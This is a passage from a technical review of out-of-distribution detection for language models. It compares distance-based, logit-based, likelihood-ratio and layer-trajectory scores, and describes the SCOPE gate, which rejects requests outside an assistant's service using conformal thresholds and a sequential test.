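Liu and colleagues put each sentence into a short template that ends with a label marking where the output begins. The model then computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A class name may take several tokens ("positive" splits into "posi" and "tive"), so they use only the logit for the first token of each name. For film reviews, this leaves two logits, one per class. If two names begin with the same token, they rename one of the classes before training, for example from "position" to "location".

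MSP is then the highest probability among these K first tokens. The energy score is the negative log-sum-exp of their K logits and excludes the rest of the vocabulary.

This procedure restores a label set for the model, although someone has to supply the K class names. It also takes the answer from a single position and the reference texts from a known dataset, so it avoids the other difficulties of scoring a free-text assistant.

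The Mahalanobis and cosine distances need less adaptation. RoBERTa has a special token at the start of the text whose hidden state represents the whole sentence. In LLaMA, each token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so Liu and colleagues use the hidden state of the last token, the only one that depends on the entire text. They then compute both distances as before.

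### Frozen models

In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues keep the models frozen and do not train them on the classification task. For far-OOD detection, the reference is either SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, or 20 Newsgroups, and the OOD texts come from other datasets. For near-OOD detection, they use half of the intents in CLINC150's banking or travel requests as the reference and the other half as OOD. For example, a request to transfer money might be in-distribution and a question about an account balance OOD. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the four model sizes.

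| Reference | OOD texts | Mahalanobis | Cosine | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | other datasets | 0.991–0.994 | 0.990–0.991 | 0.776–0.939 | 0.368–0.651 |
| 20 Newsgroups | other datasets | 0.995–1.000 | 0.993–0.999 | 0.441–0.622 | 0.491–0.571 |
| Half of the banking intents | the other half | 0.895–0.951 | 0.891–0.956 | 0.720–0.823 | 0.713–0.826 |
| Half of the travel intents | the other half | 0.895–0.959 | 0.887–0.976 | 0.584–0.739 | 0.633–0.755 |

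Both distances detect far-OOD texts almost perfectly at every model size. MSP and energy are often close to chance on these texts, and energy falls well below chance for the 7B model on SST-2.

Liu and colleagues say the logit scores are poor because an untuned model often fails to output class names. As they describe it, the template contains no instruction or list of classes, so the model is unlikely to write "positive" after a film review. Its next-token probabilities, including those of the class names, reflect whatever tends to follow such a text on the web.

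An invented example shows how this can reverse the energy score's ranking. Suppose that after a film review the model gives "posi" a logit of 3, "negative" 2.5 and the most likely token, "The", 12. After the question "Who was the first American in space?", it gives both class names a logit of 4 and the name "Alan" 14. The energies are −3.47 for the review and −4.69 for the question, so the question looks more familiar. MSP ranks them correctly, whether it is taken from the full vocabulary (about 0.00012 for the review and 0.00005 for the question) or rescaled so that the two class names add up to one (0.62 and 0.50). The paper doesn't specify which version it uses. The question's logits are higher overall, which cancels in a softmax but not in the energy. Something similar may explain why the 7B model scores 0.905 with MSP on SST-2 and only 0.368 with energy.

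The decent MSP results on SST-2 are not dependable, however. They fall from 0.939 for the 13B model to 0.776 for the 65B model. For OPT-6.7B, another base model, MSP scores 0.413 on the same data, while Mahalanobis and cosine distances still reach 0.98. The distances only require the hidden state to describe the text, so it doesn't matter whether the model can predict the experimenter's class names.

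Near-OOD detection improves with size, although not smoothly. On banking requests, the Mahalanobis distance scores 0.896, 0.905 and 0.895 for the three smaller models and 0.951 for the largest. Liu and colleagues call this a dramatic surge in performance, but one model is weak evidence for a size threshold, and on travel requests much of the gain already appears at 13B. The error rates matter more to an operator. When the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution banking requests, the cosine distance wrongly accepts 58.7% of out-of-distribution requests with the 7B model and 20.0% with the 65B model. The ranking of the scores may also be unstable on this kind of data. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.53 for cosine and 0.89 for MSP on CLINC150 banking requests with a frozen LLaMA2-7B.

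### Frozen RoBERTa does nearly as well on other domains

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, had already achieved near-perfect far-OOD detection with a frozen RoBERTa-base, which has a small fraction of LLaMA's parameters. They scaled all hidden states to length one, then used two scores, the Mahalanobis distance and the distance to the k-th nearest reference text. With 20 Newsgroups as the reference and seven other datasets as OOD, the frozen model reached AUROCs between 0.988 and 1.000. Ordinary fine-tuning on the newsgroup topics lowered the Mahalanobis AUROCs to between 0.945 and 0.981.

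Fine-tuning had the opposite effect when the OOD texts came from the same domain. Uppaal and colleagues split a collection of news items into two groups by topic and used one as OOD. The frozen model scored 0.550 with the Mahalanobis distance and 0.816 with nearest neighbours, and fine-tuning raised these scores to 0.877 and 0.925.

Their measurements of the hidden states explain both results. In the frozen model, the mean vectors of the newsgroup topics are on average only 1.5 degrees apart, while an individual post lies about 4.3 degrees from the mean of its own topic. The whole dataset therefore forms one tight cluster, and texts from other datasets fall outside it, while unseen topics from the same source fall inside. After one epoch of fine-tuning, the topic means are about 91 degrees apart, much as in the fine-tuned network of Podolskiy and colleagues, and new topics can fall in the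 detectable gaps between them. But texts from other datasets also land between the clusters and become harder to separate from them than before.

Texts from one dataset can cluster tightly because they share a length and format as well as a subject. Newsgroup posts are much longer than the questions and captions used as OOD texts in these experiments. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) tested how much length affects several scores that use the hidden states of Qwen3-0.6B, a small recent model. With ordinary text messages as the reference and spam as OOD, a score based on the spread and drift of hidden states had an AUROC of 0.919, which fell to 0.530 when Saghir compared only messages of similar length. Another distance-based score fell only from 0.890 to 0.828, and some scores improved, so length doesn't explain everything. But neither Liu and colleagues nor Uppaal and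 colleagues matched their datasets for length in the main comparisons, so an AUROC of 0.99 between newsgroup posts and short questions may partly reflect the difference in length.

### Fine-tuning the model to write the class name

Liu and colleagues next trained the 7B model to produce the right class name. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices in each layer, and computed the loss only on the tokens of the class name. The table compares AUROCs before and after training on the full datasets.

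| Reference | Accuracy after tuning | Mahalanobis | Cosine | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 97.6% | 0.991 → 0.993 | 0.990 → 0.993 | 0.905 → 0.947 | 0.368 → 0.961 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 94.4% | 0.997 → 0.995 | 0.998 → 0.993 | 0.441 → 0.959 | 0.571 → 0.968 |
| Banking | 97.3% | 0.896 → 0.958 | 0.891 → 0.964 | 0.720 → 0.936 | 0.722 → 0.930 |
| Travel | 99.1% | 0.895 → 0.980 | 0.887 → 0.978 | 0.584 → 0.942 | 0.637 → 0.948 |

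The logit scores improve most, because training makes the class names the expected next tokens after an in-distribution sentence. A film review now raises the logits of those names, and a text that doesn't look like a film review tends to raise them less, so energy works again, as it did for ordinary classifiers. Energy beats MSP on both far-OOD tests, but the distance scores still do better on all four datasets.

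The distance scores had no room to improve on far-OOD texts, but on banking requests the tuned 7B model matches the frozen 65B model. With the cosine-distance threshold set to accept 95% of supported requests, tuning reduces the share of unsupported requests accepted from 58.7% to 14.7% for banking and from 73.8% to 4.9% for travel. An operator with a fixed list of intents and enough labelled examples would therefore do better to tune a small model than to run a frozen one nine times as large.

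Liu and colleagues repeated the tuning with one, five or ten examples per class, and limited the scores to the same number of examples. The cosine distance can detect far-OOD texts well even when the model classifies poorly. With one example per class, the model labels only 53.5% of film reviews correctly, which is close to chance, but the cosine distance has an AUROC of 0.954. On 20 Newsgroups, accuracy is 46.3% and the cosine AUROC is 0.991.

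With one example per class, the Mahalanobis distance scores exactly 0.5 on all four datasets. Liu and colleagues note that this is not enough data to fit a Gaussian. Each example is its own class mean, so subtracting the mean leaves only zeros, and a covariance matrix of zeros has no inverse. With ten examples per class, the Mahalanobis distance rises to between 0.937 and 0.992, and cosine reaches between 0.968 and 0.996.

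Tuning on a few examples can also make detection worse. MSP on SST-2 falls from 0.905 in the frozen model to 0.771 with ten examples per class, then rises to 0.947 with the full dataset. The few-shot runs change both the training and validation data, which complicates the comparison.

### Writing the name or adding a classifier

The usual way to turn a language model into a classifier is to replace the layer that produces vocabulary logits with one that has an output for each class. Liu and colleagues call this discriminative fine-tuning, as opposed to the generative fine-tuning described above. They trained LLaMA both ways on SST-2 and tracked the scores during training. With generative fine-tuning, the model overfitted less and all detectors performed consistently better, with the largest difference for the distance-based detectors.

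Uppaal and colleagues found that far-OOD detection gets worse as fine-tuning goes on. With 20 Newsgroups as the in-distribution data and a dataset of sentence pairs as OOD, the AUROC for one of their training methods fell from 0.955 after the first epoch to 0.919 after the tenth. They recommended stopping early. Liu and colleagues observed the same problem with discriminative tuning of LLaMA, but report that generative tuning avoids it for distance-based scores. In their plots of the hidden states, the in-distribution texts still separate into classes, but the clusters remain separate from the OOD texts. The logit scores can still get worse if training continues too long.

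Generative tuning keeps the original output layer, so the model can learn the task by moving its hidden states towards tokens it learned in pretraining. A new classification layer has no such connection to the pretrained model, so training may have to change the hidden states more. This explanation would fit the results, but Liu and colleagues do not test it, and their direct comparison covers only one dataset with two classes. Both methods they compare also learn a classification task. Instruction tuning keeps the output layer, as generative tuning does, but it trains on a huge variety of answers instead of a few class names.

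### Does isotropy explain the cosine distance?

Liu and colleagues were struck by how well cosine distance performs, and they explain it by the directions of the hidden states. They average the cosine similarity over all pairs of sentences in a dataset and call the result anisotropy. A value near one means that all hidden states lie in a narrow cone, so cosine similarity barely distinguishes them. For RoBERTa-large the values are 0.9991 on CLINC150 as a whole, 0.9992 on banking and 0.9989 on travel. For LLaMA-7B they are 0.4731, 0.5529 and 0.5312. Liu and colleagues conclude that large language models have isotropic hidden states, meaning that they spread evenly in all directions.

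LLaMA-7B is much less anisotropic than RoBERTa-large on this measure, but a value of 0.5 does not make it isotropic. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is close to zero. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) finds that random draws from an isotropic normal distribution would be very unlikely to produce the values typical of transformers.

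Average cosine similarity is also a questionable measure of isotropy, because it depends heavily on where the mean of the data lies. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0, but adding (10, 10) to both raises it to 0.995 without changing the difference between them. RoBERTa's value of 0.999 may therefore only mean that all its hidden states share a large common component. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) instead defines a distribution as isotropic if its covariance matrix is proportional to the identity matrix, so that the data vary equally in every direction around their mean.

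A component shared by all hidden states doesn't affect the Mahalanobis distance, because the distance subtracts the mean. Stretching or squeezing the space doesn't affect it either, as long as the covariance matrix still has an inverse, because that inverse undoes the change. This weakens Liu and colleagues' use of isotropy to explain RoBERTa's errors on banking requests. After fine-tuning, RoBERTa-large scores 0.821 with the Mahalanobis distance and 0.793 with cosine, against 0.958 and 0.964 for LLaMA-7B. It often confuses questions about bills ("what are my bills this month") with questions about an account balance. If a narrow cone were the cause, the Mahalanobis distance should have removed most of its effect. A more likely explanation is that LLaMA's hidden states contain more information about what a request means.

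Cosine similarity can detect out-of-distribution inputs well even when the embeddings lie in a narrow cone. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so similarities of 0.9991 and 0.9995 can work as well as 0.3 and 0.7 if the order is right. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, for example, the frozen RoBERTa-large and the frozen LLaMA-7B both score 0.998 with cosine distance when 20 Newsgroups is the reference. Uppaal and colleagues' RoBERTa placed the newsgroup topics within a couple of degrees of each other, and nearest-neighbour distance still detected most other datasets perfectly. This result also supports cosine similarity, because for vectors of length one the squared distance equals two minus twice the cosine similarity, so both rank neighbours identically. Isotropy isn't necessary, though it may help in some cases, since LLaMA-7B beats RoBERTa-large with cosine distance on SST-2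 (0.990 against 0.919).

Later measurements suggest that only some large language models have low average similarity. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports averages, excluding the last layer, of about 0.2 for a Llama and a Mistral model but about 0.8 for a Pythia model. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found averages above 0.90 between unrelated questions in several Qwen models. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found that neither BERT nor Llama has isotropic representations of single words. The original explanation still appears in the literature, for example in the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026).

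In the frozen models, cosine and Mahalanobis scores differ by at most 0.02 in AUROC, and neither is consistently better. Cosine is clearly better only when there are too few examples to estimate a covariance matrix.

### What the experiment leaves open about assistants

These experiments used only base models and models tuned to a single classification task. Liu and colleagues also tested LLaMA2-7B, which scored slightly better than LLaMA-7B with the distances. They did not compare a base model with its chat version, so their results don't show how instruction tuning or preference tuning affects any of the four scores.

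Out-of-distribution scores could work better or worse on an instruction-tuned assistant than on a base model. The assistant can follow a prompt that lists the possible classes, so it might name one without further training, and the logit scores might not collapse as they do in a frozen base model. But preference tuning changes the token probabilities those scores depend on. Distance scores rely on hidden states, which already separate domains well in a base model, but RoBERTa's fine-tuning shows that later training can weaken this separation.

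As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct repetition of the experiment on instruction-tuned checkpoints. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, come closest with newer models. They averaged the hidden states of frozen Qwen3 models over all tokens and fitted one Gaussian to the in-distribution texts, without using class labels. On CLINC150, AUROC rose from 0.856 with the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 0.903 with the 4-billion-parameter one, while a frozen BERT scored 0.791. When SST was the in-distribution dataset and texts from other collections were OOD, however, BERT did better, scoring 0.965 against 0.934 to 0.951 for the Qwen3 models. Barkley and colleagues treat the Qwen3 models as pretrained networks and do not compare base and instruction-tuned versions,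 so their results don't isolate the effect of post-training either.

*Navigating the Unknown* (Sali and Toraman, 2025) did use an instruction-tuned assistant. It tested how well GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, handles requests from the same domain but with unknown intents. But OpenAI does not give users access to GPT-4o's hidden states, so they cannot test the two distances on it.

Operators with access to the hidden states often compress a model's weights to save memory, which also affects the scores. When Liu and colleagues reduced the frozen LLaMA-7B from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, the Mahalanobis distance on SST-2 hardly changed (0.991 to 0.990). With 8-bit numbers it fell to 0.955, and energy dropped from 0.368 to 0.228. A threshold chosen on the full-precision model may therefore not fit the compressed one.

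## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model

The distance scores need hidden states and a set of reference texts, and the logit scores need class names. A generative model also offers something simpler, the probability it assigns to the request itself. Unlike the summarisation and translation models, a model such as LLaMA predicts every token of the request from the tokens before it, so the log-likelihood of a prompt x with T tokens is

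```
log p(x) = Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1 ... x_{t-1})
```

A low value ought to mean that the model has met little text of this kind. In practice, the ranking often comes out backwards.

### Why unfamiliar inputs can have a high likelihood

The best-known demonstration that a generative model can assign higher likelihood to out-of-distribution data than to in-distribution data uses images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a generative model with exact likelihoods, on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. Held-out photographs of animals and vehicles averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and house numbers averaged 2.389, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the log-likelihood of the house numbers was about 3,300 bits per image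 higher on average.

A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing (1.833 bits against 2.958, where fewer bits mean higher likelihood). A few outliers did not cause the effect, and it also appeared in PixelCNN, which predicts an image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts tokens. However, the effect did not occur in reverse, as a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the animals and vehicles.

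*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) suggests that the most probable inputs may not be typical ones. Suppose a biased coin lands heads with probability 0.9. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, with a log-likelihood of −10.5. Each sequence with 90 heads has a log-likelihood of only −32.5, but there are so many of them that most series of flips contain roughly 90 heads. A series of 100 heads occurs about once in 38,000 series. A detector that flags low likelihoods would accept 100 heads more readily than any ordinary result. The paper therefore tests whether an input's likelihood is typical of in-distribution data, not just whether it is high.

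With text, length adds a simpler problem, since longer texts get lower likelihoods whatever they are about. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used 20 Newsgroups as the in-distribution data for Llama 2 7B. Plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.008 on film-review sentences and 0.002 on image captions, both much shorter than newsgroup posts, but 0.755 on full-length film reviews. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversed rankings to length. Averaging the log-likelihood over tokens would remove this effect, but predictable text would still score higher.

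### The likelihood ratio

If we knew the distributions of both in-distribution and OOD texts, the best test would flag a text when the ratio p_out(x) / p_in(x) exceeds a threshold. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other test would catch more OOD texts at the same false alarm rate.

A model fine-tuned on in-distribution texts gives an estimate of p_in, but p_out is unknown because nobody knows what will arrive. Plain likelihood amounts to treating p_out as the same for every text, as if random strings of characters were as likely to arrive as sentences. Zhang and colleagues instead assume that OOD inputs are ordinary human language, and use the base model as a stand-in for p_out:

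```
S(x)     = p_base(x) / p_tuned(x)

log S(x) = Σ_t [ log p_base(x_t | x_1 ... x_{t-1})
                 - log p_tuned(x_t | x_1 ... x_{t-1}) ]
```

A higher score means the text is more OOD. A token to which both models assign the same probability adds nothing to the sum, so the score removes the effect of general fluency and keeps only the effect of fine-tuning. The relative Mahalanobis distance applies a similar background correction to hidden states.

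As an invented example, suppose a bank fine-tunes a base model on questions about its payment cards, and two prompts arrive.

| Prompt | Tokens | Log-likelihood, base | Log-likelihood, fine-tuned | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A question about disputing a double charge for a hotel | 18 | −54 | −36 | −18 |
| A request for a limerick about a cat | 8 | −24 | −26 | +2 |

The fine-tuned model gives the limerick request a higher log-likelihood than the card question (−26 against −36), so plain likelihood would flag the card question first. Under the base model, both prompts average −3 per token, so they are equally fluent. Fine-tuning made the card question more predictable and the limerick request slightly less so, and the ratio therefore correctly flags the limerick request first.

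Length can still distort the ratio because the differences add up over tokens. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a general model and a small guide model trained only on in-domain text. If the general model gives every token a probability of 0.1, and the guide model gives 0.05 to in-domain tokens and 0.01 to others, the log ratio of general to guide model is 0.69 per token in the domain and 2.30 outside it. A ten-token in-domain text then scores 6.9 and a two-token out-of-domain text scores 4.6, although the out-of-domain text should score higher. Emde and colleagues therefore divide by the number of tokens. The problem is smaller when in-domain texts have negative log ratios and other texts have positive ones, as in the bank example, because length doesn't change the sign.

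### Results on whole texts

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 (7B and 13B) and Mistral-7B with LoRA on in-distribution texts, without class labels. In the newsgroup test, the ratio raised the AUROC for film-review sentences from 0.008 to 1.000 with Llama 2 7B and to 0.995 with Mistral. But Uppaal and colleagues had already reached 1.000 on the same pair with a frozen RoBERTa, so this test can't show whether the ratio improves on distance-based scores.

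Near-OOD requests are a harder test. ROSTD, like CLINC150, contains requests to a digital assistant and comes with its own OOD examples. For SNIPS, which has seven intents, Zhang and colleagues held out weather and restaurant requests. The table shows AUROCs. The first two scores use Llama 2 7B.

| Score | Uses intent labels | ROSTD | SNIPS | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | no | 0.960 | 0.912 | 0.821 |
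| Likelihood ratio | no | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.917 |
| Mahalanobis distance of Podolskiy and colleagues | yes | 0.998 | 0.978 | 0.982 |

The ratio beats plain likelihood on all three datasets, but on CLINC150 it falls well short of the classifier trained with labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CLINC150's 150 intent labels contain far more information than the few labels in the other datasets. Barkley and colleagues' label-free distance reached 0.903 on CLINC150 with a frozen model. Fine-tuning a second model may therefore add little, although the two papers may have split the data differently.

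Zhang and colleagues note that earlier researchers tried the same ratio with GPT-2 and found it worse than another method. They credit their own better results to larger models, but going from 7B to 13B made almost no difference on these datasets (0.915 on CLINC150).

The spam tests show that the ratio can do worse than plain likelihood when the assumption about p_out fails. With a model fine-tuned only on legitimate messages, the ratio detected spam in the Enron emails with an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.721 for plain likelihood. On text messages, however, the ratio scored 0.866, below plain likelihood's 0.960. Text-message spam often contains deliberate misspellings to get past filters, so it isn't the ordinary language that the base model is supposed to represent. If both models assign a misspelled word the same low probability, the word has no effect on the ratio. When Zhang and colleagues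 fine-tuned the background model on spam, the ratio reached 1.000, but this requires examples of what the detector is meant to catch.

### The question-answering experiment

The experiment closest to an assistant setting uses Llama 2 models that other groups had fine-tuned for mathematics (MetaMath), law and medicine. It treats questions from each model's specialty as in-distribution and general questions as OOD. Zhang and colleagues expected short questions to contain too little information, so they had the fine-tuned model answer each question and computed ratios for the question alone, the answer alone, the two together, and the answer given the question.

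The table gives AUROCs for the 7B models. BoolQ contains yes/no questions and PIQA questions about everyday physical tasks.

| In-distribution questions | OOD | Question | Answer | Both | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | BoolQ | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | PIQA | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | BoolQ | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
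| Competition maths (MATH) | PIQA | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Law (CaseHOLD) | BoolQ | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Law (CaseHOLD) | PIQA | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| Medicine (PubMedQA) | BoolQ | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| Medicine (PubMedQA) | PIQA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Zhang and colleagues' full results contradict their conclusion that the answer ratio consistently performs best and always exceeds an AUROC of 0.5. It has the highest AUROC of the four ratios only for the legal model, and it drops to 0.496 when the 13B version of MetaMath is used to distinguish GSM8K from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. However, it is the only one that never falls far below chance. The ratio for the answer given the question works best in several of the maths tests but fails completely for law, so an operator would need OOD examples to know which ratio to use.

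One of MetaMath's answers suggests why the answer ratio can be uninformative. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, the model wrote that they are located in 30 of 50 states, calculated that this is 60%, and ended with "The answer is: 30". The response doesn't properly answer the question, but it looks like the solutions MetaMath was trained on. Fine-tuning probably made such text more likely, regardless of the question.

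The low scores for the question alone need another explanation, because a lack of information would put the AUROC near 0.5. An AUROC of 0.05 means that the ratio reliably ranks yes/no questions as more in-distribution than school maths. One possible cause is that developers often compute the instruction-tuning loss only on the answers. When they do, the tuned model's probabilities for questions are a by-product of training, not an estimate of p_in. Zhang and colleagues do not test this, and it would not by itself explain why the same ratio works so well on PIQA.

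### What the ratio would detect in a chat model

In all these experiments, the fine-tuning data define the domain. A model tuned on legal documents makes legal text more probable than its base model does, so the ratio measures how closely a text resembles legal documents. The instruction data of a general chat model cover cooking, code, poetry and law, and these examples mainly share a request-and-answer format. The ratio between such a model and its base would therefore probably detect mostly whether a text resembles chat data. The limerick request would then look in-distribution, even though writing limericks is not one of the bank's services, and a pasted page of contract text might look OOD. This is an inference, because Zhang and colleagues tested no broadly tuned assistant. Preference tuning adds another problem, because p_tuned then no longer estimates p_in.

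Detectors of machine-written text provide some indirect support. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) divides a text's log-perplexity by a cross-perplexity, which measures how poorly one model predicts another's next-token distributions. A low score suggests that the text is machine-written. According to *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024), this method worked best with Falcon-7b and its instruction-tuned version. *SPADE* (2026) also applies it to base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen models. Comparing a base model with its tuned version therefore seems to help show whether a text resembles a model's writing. But the score is not the likelihood ratio, and recognising machine-written documents is a different task from judging a user's request.

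An operator could restore a narrow domain by fine-tuning a copy of the assistant on the service's own requests and using the original assistant as the background. Another way is to score answers with a guide model, as Emde and colleagues do. Their system samples an answer y from the general model and accepts it only if the log ratio of its probability under the general model to its probability under the guide model, divided by its number of tokens, is below a limit k. After T rejected attempts, the system declines to answer. With logarithms to base 2, an accepted answer of N tokens has a probability under the general model of at most 2^(kN) times its probability under the guide model. Over T attempts, the chance of returning that answer is at most T times this bound. The guide model never receives the prompt, so the bound holds even for prompts written to trick the assistant. The bound is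 useful only if the guide model gives unwanted answers a very low probability, which again depends on its training text.

### Following a text through the layers

The TV (trajectory volatility) score also works without labels, but uses hidden states from a single fine-tuned model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues developed it in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) because distances between final hidden states work poorly for mathematical answers. Problems from algebra, geometry, number theory and precalculus can all have the answer "1", and even different answers consist of the same few digits and symbols. One set of easy arithmetic answers had only 14 distinct tokens out of 16,136, while a set of translations had 2,980 out of 10,000. The final hidden states of unrelated problems are therefore close together, which Wang and colleagues call pattern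 collapse.

Their idea is to measure how the representation gets to this crowded region. At each layer l, they average the hidden states of the output tokens into a vector y_l. They fit a Gaussian to these vectors for the in-distribution examples, compute the new answer's Mahalanobis distance f_l to it, and average how much this distance changes from one layer to the next:

```
TV = (1/L) · Σ_l | f_l - f_{l-1} |
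```

Here L is the number of layers. In an invented example with three steps between layers, one answer has distances 10, 12, 11 and 12, and another has 10, 25, 40 and 12. Both end at 12, so the final distance cannot distinguish them, but their TV scores are 1.3 and 19.3.

Wang and colleagues also give a proof that crowded endpoints make such differences more likely. It assumes that the vectors at different layers are independent, but each layer computes its vector from the previous one. It also assumes that the vectors are uniformly distributed over an unbounded space, and no such distribution exists. The support for the score therefore comes from the experiments.

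Llama 2 7B and GPT2-XL were fine-tuned on 360 school arithmetic problems from MultiArith, with another 240 kept for testing. Far-OOD problems came from five areas of MATH, and near-OOD problems came from five other collections of arithmetic word problems. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Score | Llama 2, far | Llama 2, near | GPT2-XL, far | GPT2-XL, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged MSP | 0.787 | 0.601 | 0.705 | 0.671 |
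| Perplexity | 0.856 | 0.594 | 0.808 | 0.737 |
| Input Mahalanobis | 0.759 | 0.603 | 0.863 | 0.832 |
| Output Mahalanobis | 0.749 | 0.445 | 0.780 | 0.793 |
| TV score | 0.988 | 0.926 | 0.935 | 0.949 |

With the threshold set to catch 95% of OOD problems, the TV score on Llama 2 wrongly flagged 5.2% of in-distribution problems in the far-OOD test and 28.4% in the near-OOD test. The best older scores flagged 53.1% and 84.7%, respectively. AddSub, one of the near-OOD collections, remained difficult. Its AUROC was 0.858, but catching 95% of its problems meant flagging 82.6% of the in-distribution ones.

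The comparison probably overstates the TV score's advantage somewhat. The input distance uses the first layer, where hidden states contain little context, and the paper includes neither the relative Mahalanobis distance nor the plain distance at a middle layer, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from measuring changes between layers and how much from using the middle layers at all. In another test, on multiple-choice questions from eight school subjects, the TV score and the input distance performed about equally well overall.

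The training also differs greatly from an assistant's. At the stated batch size and number of steps, Llama 2 went through its 360 problems about 220 times. Wang and colleagues found that changes between layers shrank in the later layers for in-distribution problems but stayed large for OOD ones. They interpret this as the model finishing its reasoning early on familiar problems, but training many times on one narrow task could produce the same pattern.

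In the TV score experiments, a dataset counted as OOD if the base model could not solve it, which conflates unfamiliar problems with problems the model gets wrong. Yet the TV score barely predicted whether an individual answer was correct. For Llama 2, its rank correlation with correctness was about 0.16 on a mixture of in-distribution and OOD problems.

The outputs in the main experiment were bare results such as "40.0". An assistant usually writes out its working, so the crowding that motivated the TV score may be weaker in its outputs. Wang and colleagues examined worked solutions only with ordinary distances, using a separate sentence-embedding model. The AUROCs between areas of MATH ranged from 0.40 to 0.92, so those distances were unreliable even on longer outputs. The experiment does not show how the TV score would perform on worked solutions.

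## Rejecting requests outside an assistant's service

The likelihood ratio and the TV score use a model's fine-tuning text as their reference. A company that runs an assistant usually wants to decide for itself which requests the assistant should accept. An online shop, for example, may want its assistant to handle order tracking and returns but reject requests for medical advice, preferably before the model uses computation on an answer. The reference distribution is then the requests the shop supports, and the shop can supply examples. Some supported and unsupported requests may still look almost the same.

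Li and colleagues designed SCOPE for requests outside an assistant's service. It uses the hidden states of a frozen language model to determine whether to reject a request before the model starts generating a response.

### How SCOPE builds a gate

SCOPE uses the hidden state of the request's last token, which it can take from any layer. The final layer mainly serves to predict the next token, so information about the topic or intent may be easier to read earlier in the network. The operator therefore searches for the best layer:

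1. Collect supported requests and use 70% of them for training, 10% for setting the threshold and 20% for testing.
2. Collect examples of unsupported requests and use 70% of them for training and 30% for choosing the layer.
3. At each layer, fit a logistic regression that separates supported from unsupported training requests.
4. Keep the layer where this regression has the highest AUROC on the requests reserved for the choice.

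The score at the chosen layer is

```
S(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(w · h + b)))
```

where h is the hidden state and w and b are the fitted weights. A score near 1 means that the request looks unsupported. Li and colleagues also tried a simpler directional readout, which only measures how far h lies along the line from the mean supported request to the mean unsupported one.

The operator then sets a conformal threshold, a cut-off computed from held-out supported requests to cap the rate of false rejections. Suppose the shop has 199 of these requests and tolerates a false rejection rate of 5%. It sorts their scores and uses the 190th smallest, say 0.62, as the threshold, which leaves nine requests above it. A new supported request from the same population is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, so the chance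 of a false rejection is 10/200, or 5%. Li and colleagues state a slightly looser bound, which here is 5% plus 1/200.

The calculation works for any score, whatever its distribution, but its guarantee covers only supported requests. A random score would satisfy the same guarantee while rejecting only 5% of unsupported requests.

The guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets the shop might have drawn. With 199 requests, the true false rejection rate of a particular gate will usually lie between 2% and 8%. In Li and colleagues' tests with a 5% target, the measured rate was 1.1% on travel requests from CLINC150 and 8.6% on its banking requests. The banking figure could come from as few as 3 rejections among 35 requests. A threshold tuned on both supported and unsupported examples rejected none of the supported banking requests and caught 94% of the unsupported ones, while the conformal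 threshold caught all of the unsupported ones. The conformal method has the advantage of a guarantee, but it won't necessarily give the better trade-off on a given dataset.

### Testing a whole stream of requests

SCOPE's sequential test checks whether a gate rejects a larger share of requests than it would if all of them were supported. It keeps an evidence value that starts at 1. With the default settings and the 5.5% bound from the shop example, each rejection multiplies this value by 0.30/0.055 = 5.45 and each acceptance multiplies it by 0.70/0.945 = 0.74. The test raises an alarm when the value reaches 100.

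If the gate rejects each request with a probability of at most 5.5%, the evidence value does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, so the operator can check it after every request without increasing the risk of a false alarm. This limit applies only if the particular gate's rejection probability is at most 5.5%, which conformal calibration ensures only on average across gates.

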